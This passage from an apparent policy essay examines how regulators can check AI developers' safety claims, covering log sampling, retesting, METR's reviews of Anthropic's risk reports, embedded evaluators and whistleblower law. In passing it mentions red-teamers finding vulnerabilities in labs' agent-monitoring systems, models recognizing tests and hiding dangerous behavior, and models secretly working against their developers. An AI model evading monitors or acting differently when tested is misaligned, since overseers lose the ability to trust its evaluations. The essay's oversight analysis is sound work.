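At half an hour per entry, checking 60 entries takes 30 hours and checking 3,000 takes 1,500 hours. Sampling can therefore detect a habit of leaving things out with much less work, but it is a poor way to find a single omission.

The official is more likely to find omissions if he samples where they matter most. Suppose 4,000 of the million entries set off an alarm, and the developer left out 200 of those and nothing else. A sample of 60 from the whole log would have about a 1 percent chance of including one of the 200, compared with 95 percent for a sample of 60 from the alarms.

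If he finds three omissions among 60 entries chosen from the whole log, his best estimate is that 5 percent are missing, but the true share could plausibly be from 1 to 14 percent. That estimate is too rough to support a large fine, but he could reasonably make the developer recheck the whole log at its own expense.

The official must choose the log entries himself, after the developer has filed its report. Otherwise the developer could tidy up the entries it expected him to read. The log also has to be complete. Nobody could have found Anthropic's fourth incident by sampling the 141,000 transcripts in its first search, because the incident wasn't in them. To test for completeness, the official can pick test runs at random from another record, such as the bills for computing time, and check that each appears in the log.

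### Repeating a test

If the records leave doubt, a regulator can test the model. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, either because the information it has received is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. California and New York have not given their offices this power. An official there could try the public version as an ordinary customer, but that wouldn't show what the model can do with its safeguards off.

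The official should change one condition of the developer's test at a time rather than repeat the test exactly. Another 400 attempts by the March method would probably fail too, and he would wrongly conclude that he had confirmed the report. If follow-up questions succeed 31 percent of the time, ten attempts that use them have a 98 percent chance of at least one success.

The tests needn't take long if the testers are skilled. According to METR's list of publications, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had spent three weeks on Anthropic's system earlier in the year, with a similar result. Few governments employ people with these skills, and companies pay them very well.

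A regulator's test can also fail to elicit dangerous behavior because the model recognizes the test or because the testers know the model less well than its developer does. Finding such behavior when the developer reported none is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but finding none again is only weak evidence of safety.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Outside evaluators can do much of this work for a regulator, and METR's reviews of Anthropic show what they add. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

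In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one, and did not have the closer access that Anthropic announced that month. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but made no redactions. METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

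METR's best guess was that the rating was right, though more because of the models' limited abilities than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples that appeared only in the internal version also led Jurkovic and colleagues at METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, but readers of the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

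METR found another difference between the two versions when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two but considered it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

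The public sentence may well have been true, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it conveyed more certainty than Anthropic had. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

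An evaluator can also catch simpler mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. An official who asked only whether METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed the most useful part of each review.

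However, METR's readers face a problem similar to METR's own. From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers, but could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could give its main conclusions and describe which redactions mattered, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

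A law should keep that right to describe redactions and also send the regulator the unredacted version.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since October 2026, both companies have gone further and brought evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members also received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

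A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations, each with its own subject:

- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Apollo Research will have six people there for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice.
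- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of alignment, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyze the inside of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers agreed. The limits on scope matter in our example because none of the four subjects would lead an evaluator to check whether a model could attack a power grid, unless the model had tried to. An evaluator with an employee's ability to search the company's internal messages might come across the engineer's message.

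The rules on publication differ too. Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. But it can't publish information based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms that information or Apollo can establish it independently. If the engineer told Apollo about the power grid, OpenAI declined to confirm it, and Apollo couldn't establish it independently, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

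OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before the public hears of them. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw, but it doesn't justify keeping the finding from a regulator in the meantime.

METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. Its donors committed about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it doesn't depend on company fees. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Goodfire is a commercial business, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

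Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's reports are evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

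### Bank examiners and skilled persons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. The comparison shows what the evaluators lack.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four evaluators | US bank examiners | UK skilled persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad access, close to an employee's | An agreed subject for each | All the bank's affairs | Whatever the regulator specifies |
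| Legal right to information | None | None | Yes, including answers under oath | Yes, the firm must cooperate |
| What the public sees | Reports, with redactions | Reports, with redactions and possible delays | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| Who pays | METR's donors | METR's donors, for its own work | Banks, through fees to the regulator | The firm |

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, has long stationed examiners inside the largest ones. These examiners can see what they ask for, but they don't always follow up on what they learn. In 2010 they knew of roughly 700 internal complaints about sales practices at Wells Fargo. When they asked why there were so many, an executive replied that the bank encouraged employees to complain. The OCC found in 2017 that its examiners had not pursued the matter properly. Meanwhile, Wells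 Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts that customers may never have authorized.

A permanent team at every AI developer would be expensive for a small state office. Britain has a cheaper alternative, the skilled-person review. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can order an expert review of a particular problem at a firm. The regulator can approve the firm's choice of expert or appoint one itself. The firm pays in both cases, and the review can cost millions of pounds.

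Outside evaluators who want more work from companies have a reason to please them. In 2014 the accounting firm PwC paid a $25 million penalty to New York's Department of Financial Services over a report it had written for Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi, which the bank gave to regulators. The bank had told staff to strip payment messages of details that could reveal dealings with countries under sanctions. PwC wrote in a draft that it would have investigated differently if it had known of these instructions earlier. After the bank objected, PwC replaced this with a statement that the instructions had not affected the completeness of the data.

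New York's AI office is part of the same department, so it could learn from that case. An AI law could let the regulator choose the evaluator, set the scope, bill the developer, and receive every draft at the same time as the developer. The evaluator should also publish a version that states what the developer removed. METR already does this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, states that apart from the exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

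### The audit that California dropped

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they were following their own safety frameworks. Legislators removed that requirement, so the law makes developers report but has nobody routinely verify what they write. This is the most common criticism of SB 53, and it is largely right.

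An annual audit, unlike a skilled-person review, would have examined companies that nobody suspected. But compliance auditors check whether a company kept its promises, so if our developer's framework promised nothing about cyberattacks, the auditor could have approved the developer without learning about the power grid. In a better audit, the auditor would also examine a random sample of the log and ask, "What are the most dangerous things anyone has seen the model do?"

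### How often employees expose wrongdoing

The engineer already knows what these methods are meant to uncover. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent, more than the media (13 percent), auditors (10 percent) or the SEC (7 percent).

Other figures are higher. In its 2024 survey, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips exposed 43 percent of fraud cases and just over half of those tips came from employees. But most of the cases were frauds against an employer, such as theft by a colleague. Reporting your own company for misleading a regulator is riskier, so the 17 percent is a better guide for AI.

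Dyck and colleagues also found that in 82 percent of the cases in which an employee was named, that person claimed to have been fired, pushed into resigning or given significantly different duties. The prospect of payment seemed to encourage employees to come forward. They exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the government often pays whistleblowers a share of what it recovers, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

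Whistleblower awards set as a percentage of the fine would need some changes to work for AI. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum fine is $300,000, and an engineer at a leading developer may own shares worth many times that. A drafter could set a minimum award that doesn't depend on the fine.

### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against "covered employees" or preventing them from reporting certain dangers. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk.

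Our engineer found the power-grid ability during other work, so he probably isn't covered. California's general whistleblower law protects nearly all employees, but mainly when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, and the model's ability may not violate any law. He could therefore be fired for reporting the ability, while a member of the risk team who reported it would be protected.

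SB 53 protects only employees, so contractors are not covered. An earlier version of the bill expressly included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, but legislators dropped both groups when narrowing it. The gap in Anthropic's filters shows why that matters. The Next Web describes the people who used the unfiltered model as contractors, so some of them may have been well placed to notice that it answered questions it should have refused. METR's staff at Anthropic are probably unprotected too, since METR employs them.

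Other laws are broader. New York's general whistleblower law covers many independent contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if no law was broken. The EU's whistleblower rules also cover contractors, but a report has to concern a breach of EU law, such as the AI Act.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The company must update the employee every month and share the concerns and its responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any director the employee has accused. Connecticut requires quarterly reports to directors too. These reports make it hard for directors to claim later that they knew nothing. But a manager may shorten "the model can break into a power grid" to "one cybersecurity concern, under review", and neither state's regulator automatically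 receives a copy. The law should require companies to include the employee's own words in the directors' report and to send the same text to the regulator.

Tips can be mistaken or malicious, and a small office could receive more than it can investigate. The official can handle most tips by using them to decide which records to request, rather than treating them as proof. This also protects the source if the request is broad enough that the company can't tell who prompted it.

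The protection should cover anyone who works with a developer's models, including contractors and outside evaluators, when they report any fact they reasonably believe matters to a catastrophic risk. The engineer could then forward his message to the state without first having to work out whether anyone had broken the law.
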